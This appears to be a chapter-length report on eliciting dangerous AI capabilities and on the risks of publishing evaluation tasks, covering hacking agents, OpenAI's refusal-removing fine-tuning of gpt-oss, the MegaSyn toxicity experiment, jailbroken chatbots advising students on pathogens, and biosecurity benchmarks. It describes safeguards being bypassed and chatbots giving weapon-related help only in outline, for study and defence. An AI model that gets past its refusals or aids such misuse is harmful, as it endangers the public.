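### Which methods carry over to other models and tasks

Evaluators have five main ways to raise a model's score. They can change the prompt, for instance by including solved examples or asking the model to reason before it answers. They can give the model tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. They can also build a scaffold around it, let it try many times and choose among the attempts, or fine-tune it.

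*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods of this kind, which it calls post-training enhancements. Step-by-step reasoning helps with many kinds of problem, though the benefit is largest in mathematics and logic and usually grows with the size of the model. Scaffolds that help a model plan and correct its mistakes are also fairly general, but a calculator helps only with arithmetic. One small model in the survey learned to use five tools, including a calculator, a search engine and a translator. On factual questions and mathematics, it beat a model trained with 20 times as much computing power, but it showed no significant improvement on translation despite having a translator.

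Repeated attempts help most when somebody can recognise the right answer quickly and easily. A hacking contest is ideal because a computer checks the flag. Someone in a laboratory might need weeks to find out that a suggestion was wrong, so a hundred suggestions would be of little use to them.

UK AISI is less optimistic about transfer than the survey, calling current methods "often inconsistent and poorly transferable across models and tasks". The two views can both be right if general ideas transfer but their details do not. Any developer can use the idea of giving a model a debugger, but a prompt that an evaluator has reworded forty times to suit one model may not help another. Publishing that prompt would then help other developers less than its effect on the original score suggests.

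### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of ten points on a biology test and a gain of ten points on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues wanted a common unit, and chose training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ reaches performance $p$, and an enhancement raises this to $p^*$. Let $C'$ be the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach $p^*$. The compute-equivalent gain is

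$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Their verifier example shows how the gain is calculated. A version of GPT-3 with between 6 and 7 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem in a set of math word problems. A copy of the same model, fine-tuned to judge whether a solution was likely to be correct, chose the best one. Together they beat a version with 175 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned to answer directly. Both sizes of GPT-3 had trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size, and the larger version had used about 26 times as much. Because the smaller model with its verifier did better than the larger one, the compute-equivalent gain is more than 26.

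The fine-tuning took little compute. It used 7,500 problems with 100 solutions each and about 200 tokens (short pieces of text) per solution, or 150 million tokens in total. GPT-3's original training used 300 billion, so fine-tuning added about 0.05% to the training compute. Running the system, however, took 200 times as much compute per question. That would matter very little to someone who needs one correct answer, though it would matter a great deal to a company with a million customers.

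Most of the enhancements in the survey had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from papers by other researchers, who had reason to choose benchmarks on which their methods did well. A high gain can also mean only that extra training does little to improve scores on that particular benchmark. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from step-by-step reasoning with a more recent family of models, they got a smaller figure.

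The survey is now mainly of historical interest because developers have since trained reasoning and tool use into models. This raises the default score and leaves less for an evaluator to add, but a gap remains between default and elicited scores. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) measured this gap on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, using 3,900 test items. The model's score rose by 0.17 to 0.22 when it built its own scaffold, and by up to 0.31 when stronger models built it. These score gains can't be converted into compute, but they are large for a recent model.

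If a strong model can write good scaffolds for a weaker one, a small company or an attacker can do elicitation without hiring an expert or reading an evaluator's paper. Any particular published scaffold is then less of a hazard, but evaluators have to do more before they can claim to have matched the performance a determined user could elicit.

### Naptime and Big Sleep

In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes tests of whether models can find and exploit flaws in programs. Meta's researchers concluded that none of the models did very well. The test gave a model an entire program, asked for a single string of text that would break it, and allowed no reasoning.

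Glazunov and Brand (2024) work at Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown security flaws. They thought the test was unrealistically hard, because people who find flaws form a guess, try it and revise it. Their system, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, run small programs, and use a debugger, which shows what a program is doing as it runs. It also checked each answer automatically.

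The table shows their results on the buffer-overflow tests, in which a model must exploit a program that writes past the end of the memory set aside for its input. A score of 1.00 means the model solved every test.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
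| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Twenty attempts with the original prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only to 0.20, while a single attempt with Naptime reached 0.71. Most of the improvement came from the tools and the reasoning. These barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, which apparently couldn't chain the steps together reliably. Gemini 1.5 Flash also scored poorly until the team added a sentence explaining the task, after which it reached 0.72 in twenty attempts.

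A second set of tests showed a smaller gain. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with Naptime, but the team then found that many of the programs had an unintended and much easier way to crash. With that removed, the score fell to 0.55. Meta's prompt scored 0.32 on the corrected tests, with the same number of attempts and a tool that made crashes easier to detect.

Less than five months later, Google Project Zero (2024) announced that Naptime had "evolved into Big Sleep", a joint project with Google DeepMind, and that the new agent had found a real flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The researchers had given the agent recent changes to the SQLite code and asked it to look for related, unfixed problems. The flaw was a memory error that an attacker could probably have exploited. SQLite's developers fixed it the day it was reported, before it had appeared in an official release. The team believed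 this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable flaw of this kind in widely used software.

Big Sleep would very likely exist even if Meta had never published its benchmark, although the sequence looks like a clear case of an evaluation turning into a capability. Glazunov and Brand had been building their framework to find flaws since mid-2023, before the benchmark came out. They ran it on the benchmark to show what Meta's test had missed, and wrote that optimising for the benchmark was not their main goal.

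The case shows that the same software can be used both to measure how well a model finds flaws and to find them. A system good enough for the first use needs little more work to be ready for the second. Glazunov and Brand also noted that people could use the environment to generate successful attempts and fine-tune a model on them, which would make the model itself better at finding flaws.

It is unclear whether this was harmful. The SQLite flaw was fixed, and defenders have an advantage when they can search code before its release. Google Project Zero also warned against making too much of one result. The team thought a conventional testing program written for the specific target would probably be at least as effective, although it had run a standard program of that kind for 150 hours of processor time without finding the SQLite flaw.

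### Ordinary repairs to a hacking agent

An evaluator can produce a large increase without Project Zero's expertise. A team at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 challenges (29%) from InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag challenges at high-school level. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from the nonprofit Palisade Research, later reported a solve rate of 95% (81 of 85).

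The researchers raised the agent's performance with methods that were already public. The agent could see the full record of what it had done, had access to the programs it kept trying to use, wrote down its reasoning before each step, paused once to plan, and got five attempts at each challenge. A more elaborate method that explored several lines of attack in parallel did no better. When the researchers undid one change at a time, most losses were between two and four challenges. The largest loss from a change to the software was eight challenges, after they removed a feature that kept the model's commands in a valid format. The agent's success came from many small fixes that any engineer building a commercial agent would also make.

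The jump from 29% to 95% overstates what elicitation achieved, because Turtayev and colleagues also used newer models. With the basic agent and one attempt, GPT-4o solved 30% of the challenges and o1-preview solved 57%. The final agent used o1-preview for planning and GPT-4o for the rest, so a fairer estimate of the gain from elicitation is 38 points, from 57% to 95%. Some answers may also have been in the models' training data, since the agent sometimes gave the flag for a different challenge. The team tried to measure this, but the results were inconclusive.

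Turtayev and colleagues published their work because they thought earlier evaluations had led people to underestimate the risk, and their result corrects that underestimate. It also gives developers a tested list of small improvements, all of which they could have found in the literature. The finding that the simple version was enough might save them some time.

### Models trained to be dangerous

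Fine-tuning raises a harder problem than prompts or scaffolds because it creates a new model. OpenAI faced this problem before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The gpt-oss models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, and OpenAI can't take them back or stop people from retraining them. The rate at which the released version refuses harmful requests would therefore be weak evidence of what a capable attacker could turn it into.

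*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained the larger gpt-oss model to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. The researchers assumed an attacker with skilled engineers, good training infrastructure and more than a million dollars to spend on computing. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, without damaging its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with web access, and separately in cybersecurity, on capture-the-flag challenges.

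For the biology training, the team used several public benchmarks that other researchers had created to measure what models know. For the cybersecurity version, the team used Cybench to decide when to stop training. The evaluators themselves thus used test sets to make a model more dangerous.

The biology version improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all of OpenAI's own tests except one, where it was one point ahead. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The two models did about equally well on four tests from SecureBio, an outside nonprofit.

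The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and every model failed completely on simulated computer networks without hints. Other methods, such as generating several next steps and having the model choose one, added at most four points. The model mostly failed for ordinary reasons such as wasting time, mishandling its tools or giving up on a good approach. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent, which left little for further training to bring out. GPT-4 Turbo's very large gap on the buffer-overflow tests a year earlier is therefore a poor guide to how much elicitation adds to a model that already works well as an agent.

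OpenAI withheld the specially trained weights and published only a general account of the procedure. Wallace and colleagues judged that the benefits of being open about the procedure outweighed what an attacker could learn. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the tests used the company's "field-leading training stack", which outsiders also lack.

Since the original model is public, keeping the modified ones secret protects only the work of modifying it. An attacker would still have to collect the data, pay for the computing and know how to run the training. The secrecy has some value in biology, where that work made a difference, but in cybersecurity someone who stole the modified model would have gained almost nothing over the public one.

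The situation is different for a closed model, because someone who stole the fine-tuned weights would get both the underlying model and the dangerous training. Barnett and Thiergart see special fine-tuning as one of the few advantages evaluators can have over attackers, but they note that this advantage lasts only as long as nobody steals the weights, and they doubt that AI companies could stop a determined state from doing so.

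The study may also have missed some of what the model could do, because its datasets were fairly small and its scaffolds were basic. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same training, so those models' worst-case capabilities were probably higher than their scores suggest.

### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Shevlane and colleagues compare making especially dangerous models to gain-of-function research in virology. Both kinds of researcher make something more dangerous to learn how dangerous it could become. What they make could escape the lab, and other people could copy the published method. Critics in both fields can ask whether there would have been anything to warn about without the research.

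The comparison to virology works poorly for prompts and scaffolds. A virologist who makes a virus more transmissible may have created something new, whereas an evaluator who finds a better prompt for a public model has found an ability that was already available to every user and that an attacker might have found first. Fine-tuning is closer to virology because the model can learn something new, but it is hard to separate new abilities from existing ones that the training exposes. OpenAI's biology run both removed refusals, which exposed what the model already knew, and improved the model's skills.

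Unlike an escaped virus, which can spread from person to person without anyone's help, a stolen model does nothing until somebody runs it, unless it can copy itself from one computer to another. That is one of the abilities evaluators look for.

In some ways, though, the virology comparison understates the risk. A thief can copy a model perfectly any number of times and leave the original in place so that nobody notices. A method that makes a model better at planning and checking its work is also valuable to every company that sells AI, whereas there is no market for a more transmissible influenza virus. Besides escape and misuse, which are virologists' main worries, evaluators have to worry about their methods becoming standard practice in industry.

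### What evaluators know that developers don't

Developers rarely need an evaluator to teach them how to get more out of a model. Palisade's agent used techniques from papers more than a year old, and it was simpler than the agents that other groups built for MLE-bench. OpenAI described its scaffolds for the gpt-oss study as basic. The study's training methods were stronger, and they came from the people who build OpenAI's products. In these cases, the techniques passed from capability research to evaluation.

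Expert knowledge is the main exception. Glazunov and Brand designed Naptime around how skilled people look for flaws, and they found that many published approaches went against their experience. Machine-learning engineers may not know how a good security researcher works, or what a microbiologist checks first when a culture dies. An evaluator who turns that knowledge into software has made something a developer might not already have.

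Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but Davidson and colleagues warned that many more could afford to enhance one, perhaps in ways its developer had not expected. OpenAI may already know an evaluator's basic methods, but they may still be quite useful to a small group with a downloaded model. ARC Evals, the team that became METR, withheld details of the agents it built.

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) is a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It says that competing companies and countries could have good reason to tell each other about some findings, such as the discovery that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse. But it says that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, "rather than just testing them", could be sensitive to share.

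The distinction between a finding and a method is useful, but testing is hard to separate from eliciting, because a test without serious elicitation produces a falsely low score, as Naptime showed. The same section of the document also calls for research into more reliable ways of eliciting harmful capabilities, so its contributors are asking the field to produce knowledge that they would hesitate to see circulate.

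UK AISI leans further towards sharing. It wants common tools, norms and places to exchange results responsibly across the "AI safety, security, and broader capabilities communities", the last of which includes the people who would use better elicitation to build better products. It has published a checklist of its own practices, which mostly covers how to run a sound experiment, such as choosing a proper baseline, doing a pilot study and keeping test material out of the training data. The checklist also includes some general advice on prompts and scaffolds. It would mainly help an attacker run more careful experiments.

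## What published tasks and results reveal to people who would misuse them

An evaluation's tasks, answers and scores might help someone who wants to hurt people, though general advice on running experiments is not much use to them. Suppose the developer in the yeast example had instead written its 60 problems about a dangerous laboratory procedure and published the whole evaluation. A man who wants to carry out the procedure downloads it.

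Someone who wants to misuse a published microbiology benchmark might learn something new from its answers, such as why his cultures keep dying. The choice of problems also shows him which steps microbiologists expect a beginner to fail at. A model's score of 55% suggests that an AI system can already help with a good part of the procedure. If the developer tested several models, their ranking shows him which one to use. He can also use the grader to score the answers of a model he has downloaded, then retrain the model and score it again.

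### Data, ideas and attention

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint for a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough for a well-prepared person who can work out the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out a dangerous possibility, even when every fact about it is already public.

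The content of published tasks and results is a data hazard. Showing that something is feasible is an idea hazard, and Bostrom notes that the demonstration alone can make it more likely that someone else will copy it. Selection and ranking are attention hazards because they shorten an attacker's search through countless ways to do harm for one that will work. The better defenders become at concentrating on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker. An evaluator who correctly identifies the critical capability, as Gekker and colleagues advise, produces a task list that shows attackers where to focus their effort.

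A grader fits these categories less neatly because it is a tool that produces new information about any answer someone gives it, including answers the evaluators never thought of.

Publishing a task can show an attacker which of a million public pages matter. Evaluators often defend publication by saying that the material is already on the internet, which is a good reply to worries about the content itself but a weak one to worries about pointing attackers to it. Secrecy can draw attention too. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, an evaluator who publishes 59 problems and redacts the sixtieth draws readers' attention to the one withheld.

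### How much a leaked question would teach

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research institute Epoch AI, reviews what eight AI companies had disclosed about their biological tests. It examines how well the tests measure risk and does not discuss leaks. But the features that make a test realistic also affect how much someone could learn from a stolen copy.

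Someone who memorised the answers to the multiple-choice questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) would know some hazardous facts, but could probably have found most of them in a textbook. In part of LAB-Bench, a broader test of biology research skills, the model must find an error inserted into a public laboratory protocol. Ho and Berg object that a real attacker could just use the correct protocol. For the same reason, an attacker would learn almost nothing from a leaked answer.

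An attacker would learn more from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Its questions are about troubleshooting virology experiments and were designed to be impossible to look up. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, so the correct answers might well be new to an attacker.

Each answer helps only a reader who has the problem it solves. A leaked question also does not provide the manual skill that people gain from laboratory work or access to a well-equipped laboratory, two obstacles that Ho and Berg discuss and that written tests barely test.

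A leaked answer is also less useful when people can ask an AI model instead. By June 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had scored 43.8% on the VCT, about twice the experts' average. A person with access to such a model can ask about his exact problem, which is more convenient than looking for a leaked question that covers it. But the model may refuse to help, and an expert has already checked the leaked answer. o3 got more than half of the test questions wrong, and a beginner can't easily tell which of its answers to trust.

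People disagree about how much the newer models reveal. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) drew on more than a dozen conversations that experts had with chatbots. One scientist asked how to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic and received 8,000 words of instructions. He thought the instructions contained errors but could still have significantly helped a malicious person. The companies replied that the conversations did not give enough detail for anyone to cause harm, and Google added that its newest models would no longer answer that request.

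If the scientists are right, most leaked quiz questions add little to what a persistent user can already get. The most hazardous content is in the questions that leading models still get wrong, so publishing a test that every model passes would raise fewer worries about what it teaches. But evaluators need the questions that models get wrong to tell one leading model from another. Ho and Berg found that, of the three benchmarks, only the VCT still left models much room to improve.

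### What a task list points to, and which model to ask

Newspaper readers will get conflicting ideas about which part of making a biological weapon is hardest. One virologist told The New York Times that making a virus from scratch was like taking a Swiss watch apart and putting it back together. A bioweapons expert said that experienced people tend to have more trouble with a later stage. A task list that experts had agreed on would settle the matter better than these interviews, particularly if it included the share of novices who failed each task.

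Chatbots can also point out hazards. An AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test a model before its release, and he said it answered "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Another model listed threats to livestock and estimated the economic damage from each. An attacker can therefore get suggestions without any published evaluation. He would have to judge their quality himself, whereas evaluators have already paid experts to do so.

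Some companies seem to withhold evaluation material that could help attackers. Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4 could help people plan the acquisition of a biological weapon, but it did not publish the scoring rubric. Ho and Berg think the company may have wanted to protect dangerous information. That would be reasonable, because the rubric probably lists the parts of a workable plan and gives points for each. An attacker could use it to choose what to work on and to check their plan.

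They doubt that this explains everything companies leave out. In the same trial, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was apparently five times that, or 125%. Anthropic did not say whether the scale stopped at 100%. Stating the maximum score would help readers understand the result without helping anybody build a weapon.

A ranking of models by general ability reveals very little, since companies already advertise their scores. A ranking by how well models refuse dangerous requests is more sensitive. The New York Times mentions a report that compared how well leading chatbots refuse high-risk biological requests, and it named a company whose latest model did worse than the others. Anyone could learn this by testing each chatbot, but companies watch for such requests and close accounts, so the ranking lets a person planning misuse avoid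 the risk of being noticed while testing.

Still, the same publicity puts pressure on the company to fix its model, and the ranking is out of date once it does. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so a published finding that the model is both skilled and compliant stays true of the copies they keep.

### A drug-discovery model turned round

In 2020, a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak about how people might misuse AI for drug discovery. The company's program, MegaSyn, invents molecules and searches for ones that other models score highly. A molecule normally gains points for a predicted effect on a disease and loses them for predicted toxicity. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened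 when the company rewarded toxicity instead.

In less than six hours, the program produced 40,000 molecules that scored above the team's threshold. They included several known chemical weapons, none of which were in the training data, and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic than the known ones. The team did not make or test any of the molecules, or check whether anyone could make them.

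This demonstration used a specialised program, not a general AI model, but it shows the effect of feedback more clearly than any benchmark does. The company had built its toxicity predictor to keep patients safe. Urbina and colleagues point out that the better such a predictor becomes, the better it can steer a search towards toxic compounds. A grader that recognises dangerous answers so that evaluators can count them can be misused in the same way.

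The team withheld the details of its method from readers but not from reviewers. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Sean Ekins recalls that the journal and its reviewers asked for further cuts, even though the datasets and software were widely available. The company has never shared the molecules. Ekins adds that people emailed to ask for them without saying who they were or why they wanted them. In Bostrom's terms, the team withheld the data but released the idea, and it also reported how quickly and cheaply the idea had worked.

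In *A different shade of grey* (2022), Chris von Csefalvay argues that there was no secret to release, because almost anyone who designs drugs by computer knows that a program that minimises toxicity can also maximise it. He estimates that the conversion would take a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. He also thinks the threat is very small in practice, because the models can't reliably predict whether a molecule can feasibly be made, weapons need many properties besides toxicity, and states that want such weapons already have effective ones. He mainly fears that the alarm will lead to rules that hinder honest research without stopping a determined government.

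His point about practice is persuasive. A grader is useful only to the extent that its predictions match real-world results, and nobody knows how many of the 40,000 molecules would be as toxic as the program predicted. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, likewise says the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect the software, but not that the molecules are toxic.

His claim that everyone knew is harder to accept. Urbina and colleagues had spent decades using computers to improve human health, and they had not considered misuse until the invitation arrived. "The thought had never struck us," they write. Attention hazards exist because people can know everything an idea requires and still not think of it. The paper was therefore most likely to inform people who had the skills but had not thought of using them this way. Experienced weapons designers would have learned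 little from it, and a person with no knowledge of chemistry could not have done much with it.

The outside experts in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* also disagreed. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist, thought the team was right to stop once it had demonstrated the threat. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, said that what looks possible in theory has often failed in practice, and that regulation might be premature. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher, thought generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the creation of weapons.

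The paper reached people who could act. The team briefed the White House science office, and the company decided to restrict access to its own models. But it also drew far more attention than anyone had planned. The journal published it early by mistake, then made it free to read for a month to make amends. Ekins thinks the war at the time increased the attention further. Evaluators can choose which details to publish, but they have much less control over how many people read them.

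### One hour in a classroom

In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) tested whether general chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Students without a scientific background, taking a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with instructors in three groups of three or four. Each group had an hour, one computer and access to several chatbots, including GPT-4.

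The chatbots suggested four pathogens and gave advice on how to obtain them. They offered most of this freely. Two groups sometimes met refusals, which they bypassed with tricks they had found online, and the third group met none. Soice and colleagues concluded that existing safeguards were inadequate. They recommended that outside experts test new models before release, that developers remove a small set of publications from their training data, and that suppliers of synthetic DNA check all orders.

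The authors also acknowledge that the chatbots could not yet reliably guide a beginner to causing a pandemic and omitted an important requirement for one of the pathogens. The students had already heard experts talk about biological risks. The authors call the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" and say they did not repeat prompts or keep detailed records.

The paper contains no transcripts, but it names the pathogens and describes weak points in the controls on biological materials in order to recommend repairs. It treats the risk of publication as tolerable because none of the pathogens within a non-scientist's reach was likely to cause a pandemic, even if someone released it. It says that one of the four would certainly cause a pandemic but is too difficult for a non-scientist to make. This reasoning depends on what the chatbots happened to say in 2023. The paper also predicts that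 scientists will identify more dangerous pathogens, and publishing a report on the same exercise would then be much harder to justify.

The best-known criticism of this kind of evidence is *Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. 1a3orn examines every source on biological risk in a policy paper that argued against openly releasing some future models, including the work of Soice and colleagues, and concludes that none of them is good evidence. For 1a3orn, good evidence has to show that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that lacking this information is a real obstacle to making a weapon.

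The classroom exercise can't show that either condition holds. No group worked with a search engine alone, and the students with chatbots could also search the web on their own devices, so nobody can say how much the chatbots contributed. On the second condition, The New York Times reports that later research, including a study that AI companies supported, found chatbots helpful for learning some laboratory skills but not particularly helpful with the full range of tasks needed to make a virus.

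Some people who work in biosecurity say they can't publish their best evidence because it would be dangerous. This may be true, but it means asking outsiders to accept restrictions based on experiments they will never see. Critics respond that an organisation in that position has to be especially careful with the reasoning it does publish.

If the critic is right that the chatbots gave the students nothing they could not have found with a search engine, readers of the paper would have learned few new facts, and its publication did less harm than it might seem. If the critic is wrong, the finding was important and disclosing it was more dangerous. In both cases the paper still poses an attention hazard, because it gathered scattered public facts into a few pages and showed readers that they belonged together.

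Kevin Esvelt, who conceived the study, also made the point to a much smaller audience. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT for help assembling a dangerous pathogen, put the unassembled pieces in test tubes and packed them in a box, which a colleague took to a White House meeting on biological risks. The officials could see how far a chatbot's instructions had taken him without him publishing them. The New York Times later described the demonstration but withheld the name of the pathogen.

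### Whether anyone has misused a published evaluation

Two news reports from 2026 describe people who may have tried to use AI for biological harm. Dustin Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, summarises a report by Anthropic on eight months of misuse. Some scientists had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. One wanted help with a grant application for work that would make a virus more harmful, apparently at a military research institute. Anthropic closed the accounts, although it could not tell whether the research was legitimate. The New York Times reports that police in India arrested a doctor on suspicion of planning an attack with a toxin. An investigator said the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered searches.

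Neither article links any of these cases to a published evaluation. The suspects asked an AI system directly, as one would expect if asking a chatbot is easier than studying a benchmark.

This is some evidence that misuse does not commonly start from published evaluations, but weak evidence that it never does. Anthropic can see what people type into Claude but not what they read beforehand. Someone who downloads a task set and uses it to retrain an open-weight model on his own computer does not have to contact an AI company. An attacker who learned from a news story which model to use would probably not mention the story to the model.

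Biological attacks are also so rare that the lack of any linked to a published evaluation is weak evidence of safety. The New York Times counts a few dozen attacks since 1970, most of them fairly small. If the number were 36, one would expect about two in the roughly three years since Soice and colleagues published their paper. Even if one attack in ten drew on a published evaluation, which would be an alarming rate, the chance that neither of those two did would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

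The emails to Ekins show that some people want the dangerous products of this kind of research, but the senders may have been curious chemists or journalists.

### Why cyber evaluations are easier to publish

When an evaluator finds a software flaw, the maintainers can repair it. Google, for example, announced Big Sleep's discovery of a flaw in SQLite only after the developers had fixed it. By then a description of the flaw was of little use to an attacker, but other developers could still learn from it.

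A short delay before publication may achieve very little in biology, although it gives a software company time to fix a flaw. A vaccine or treatment takes far longer to develop than a software fix, and millions of people then have to receive it. If an evaluation reveals an effective way to harm people with a pathogen, that information may therefore stay useful to attackers for many years.

The contrast is not complete, since some defences against biological weapons are software, such as the programs that DNA suppliers use to check orders. The New York Times describes a study in which AI tools generated thousands of variants of dangerous sequences that this software missed. The researchers suggested an improvement to the software at the same time. This biological disclosure worked much like a cyber one because the weakness was in a program that somebody could update.

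A software patch protects only the people who install it. Many organisations run old software for years, and a published attack remains useful against them until they update. Patching one program also doesn't reduce an attacker's general ability to find flaws in others.

Most cyber evaluation tasks don't disclose a live weakness, because capture-the-flag programs are deliberately vulnerable and a leaked answer doesn't give access to a real system. The scaffold and automatic grader are more useful to an attacker, who can point them at real software or use them to train a model. In biology, the expert-written questions and answers are more sensitive, and automatic feedback is less useful because a program can't check whether an experiment would work. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss more dangerous also suggests a limit to how much published tasks help, because training partly on public biology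 benchmarks still left the model behind o3 on nearly all of the company's own tests.

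## Keeping evaluation tasks out of circulation

Evaluators can write tasks that would do little harm if they leaked, limit who receives them, set terms for recipients, and mark or scramble the files. These measures protect against contamination, where tasks end up in training data and make scores unreliable, and against misuse, where people use the tasks to cause harm.

Suppose the 60 problems about a dangerous laboratory procedure appear on a public website, and a program that collects training text copies the page. Next year's models would then do well on problems they have already seen, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. The evaluators could fix the test by writing 60 new problems, but anyone who saved the page would still have the answers to the old ones.

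Contamination can make a model look more dangerous than it is if the model has memorised the answers to a test of hazardous knowledge. It can also make a model look safer than it is, if the model has trained on the requests in a refusal test, which measures whether it turns down hazardous requests.

### Questions that stop short of the hazard

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, set out to write hazardous-knowledge questions that anyone could safely read. They objected that AI companies kept such tests private, leaving outside researchers with no common way to measure the problem or work on unlearning. Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it loses a chosen kind of knowledge. The version they describe has 4,157 multiple-choice questions (1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry) and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

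The writers chose three kinds of knowledge that are close to hazardous knowledge. Some questions cover precursors, which a person would have to learn first. Others cover neighbouring knowledge. In chemistry, for example, a single topic can range from harmless to very sensitive, so the writers took questions from near the boundary. The rest cover components, such as a cyberweapon's payload, trigger or way of spreading, without describing a whole weapon.

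The team then immediately dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed every question in those fields. Finally, outside lawyers helped the team check the set against American export controls, which restrict the sharing of some technical information as well as goods. The team also left out some subjects, including any new information about how to release a pathogen.

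The experts judged questions one at a time, so this process can miss questions that are harmless alone but can still help someone when combined with 200 others on the same subject. Some of the biology questions cover ways around controls on dangerous materials. Li and colleagues consider this acceptable because an unskilled person could find most of the information through routine searches, but the benchmark still collects it in one place.

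Harmless questions are useful only if scores on them track harmful knowledge. To test this, the team used 122 sensitive biology questions that it had filtered out and kept private. It tested two open models on both the public and the private questions, before and after unlearning. On the public biology questions, unlearning cut one model's score from 65.5% to 29.3% and the other's from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Scores on the private questions were similar to those on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

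The public questions therefore seem to be a fair substitute for the private ones. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two models, and the private questions had the same format and came from the same project as the public ones. The evidence also can't show that people could use the model to build anything. Li and colleagues say that a low-scoring model probably lacks the necessary knowledge, but a high-scoring model may still be unable to put the facts together.

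The filtering does not protect against contamination. Many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably already in the models' training data, and any developer can now train on the questions too.

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) question the use of safer stand-ins, such as *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, in place of the bacterium that causes plague. Less public information is available about laboratory work with plague than with *E. coli*, but a great deal is available about plague's history as a weapon. A model has therefore learned different things about the two, and evaluators can't assume that it will be less capable with plague.

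The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3) names real pathogens in its 1,010 prompts but has no answer key, so a stranger who obtained it would get questions and no instructions. The lack of a key makes grading harder. In a trial on one model, 15 experts had to rate 942 responses for accuracy, completeness and other qualities. The experts sometimes disagreed, and the team discarded any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from the median. A multiple-choice test avoids such disagreements because a computer marks it consistently.

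Keeping the benchmark's answers offline prevents only the simplest kind of training, in which a model memorises a published key. A developer with the prompts could still hire experts to write answers, or have another AI model grade the attempts and use its scores as a reward. Ackerman and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that models can't be trained on the benchmark because the correct answers are not online.

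The team's earlier paper shows that a better test can also be more dangerous if it leaks. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) argues that a large set of unconnected questions can make a model look safer than it is. A model might fail three-quarters of the questions, while the quarter it answers correctly adds up to fairly complete instructions for one step of an attack. The team therefore asked ten biosecurity experts to break a bacterial attack down into 9 categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks, and matched questions to the tasks.

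The ordered structure lets evaluators see which steps a model helps with, but it would also be more useful to an attacker than thousands of scattered questions. The team published the categories and elements, which it thought added nothing to the existing literature, along with a few sample tasks. It restricts the full ordered list to vetted users because the list could serve as a "blueprint".

### Restricted sets and held-out tasks

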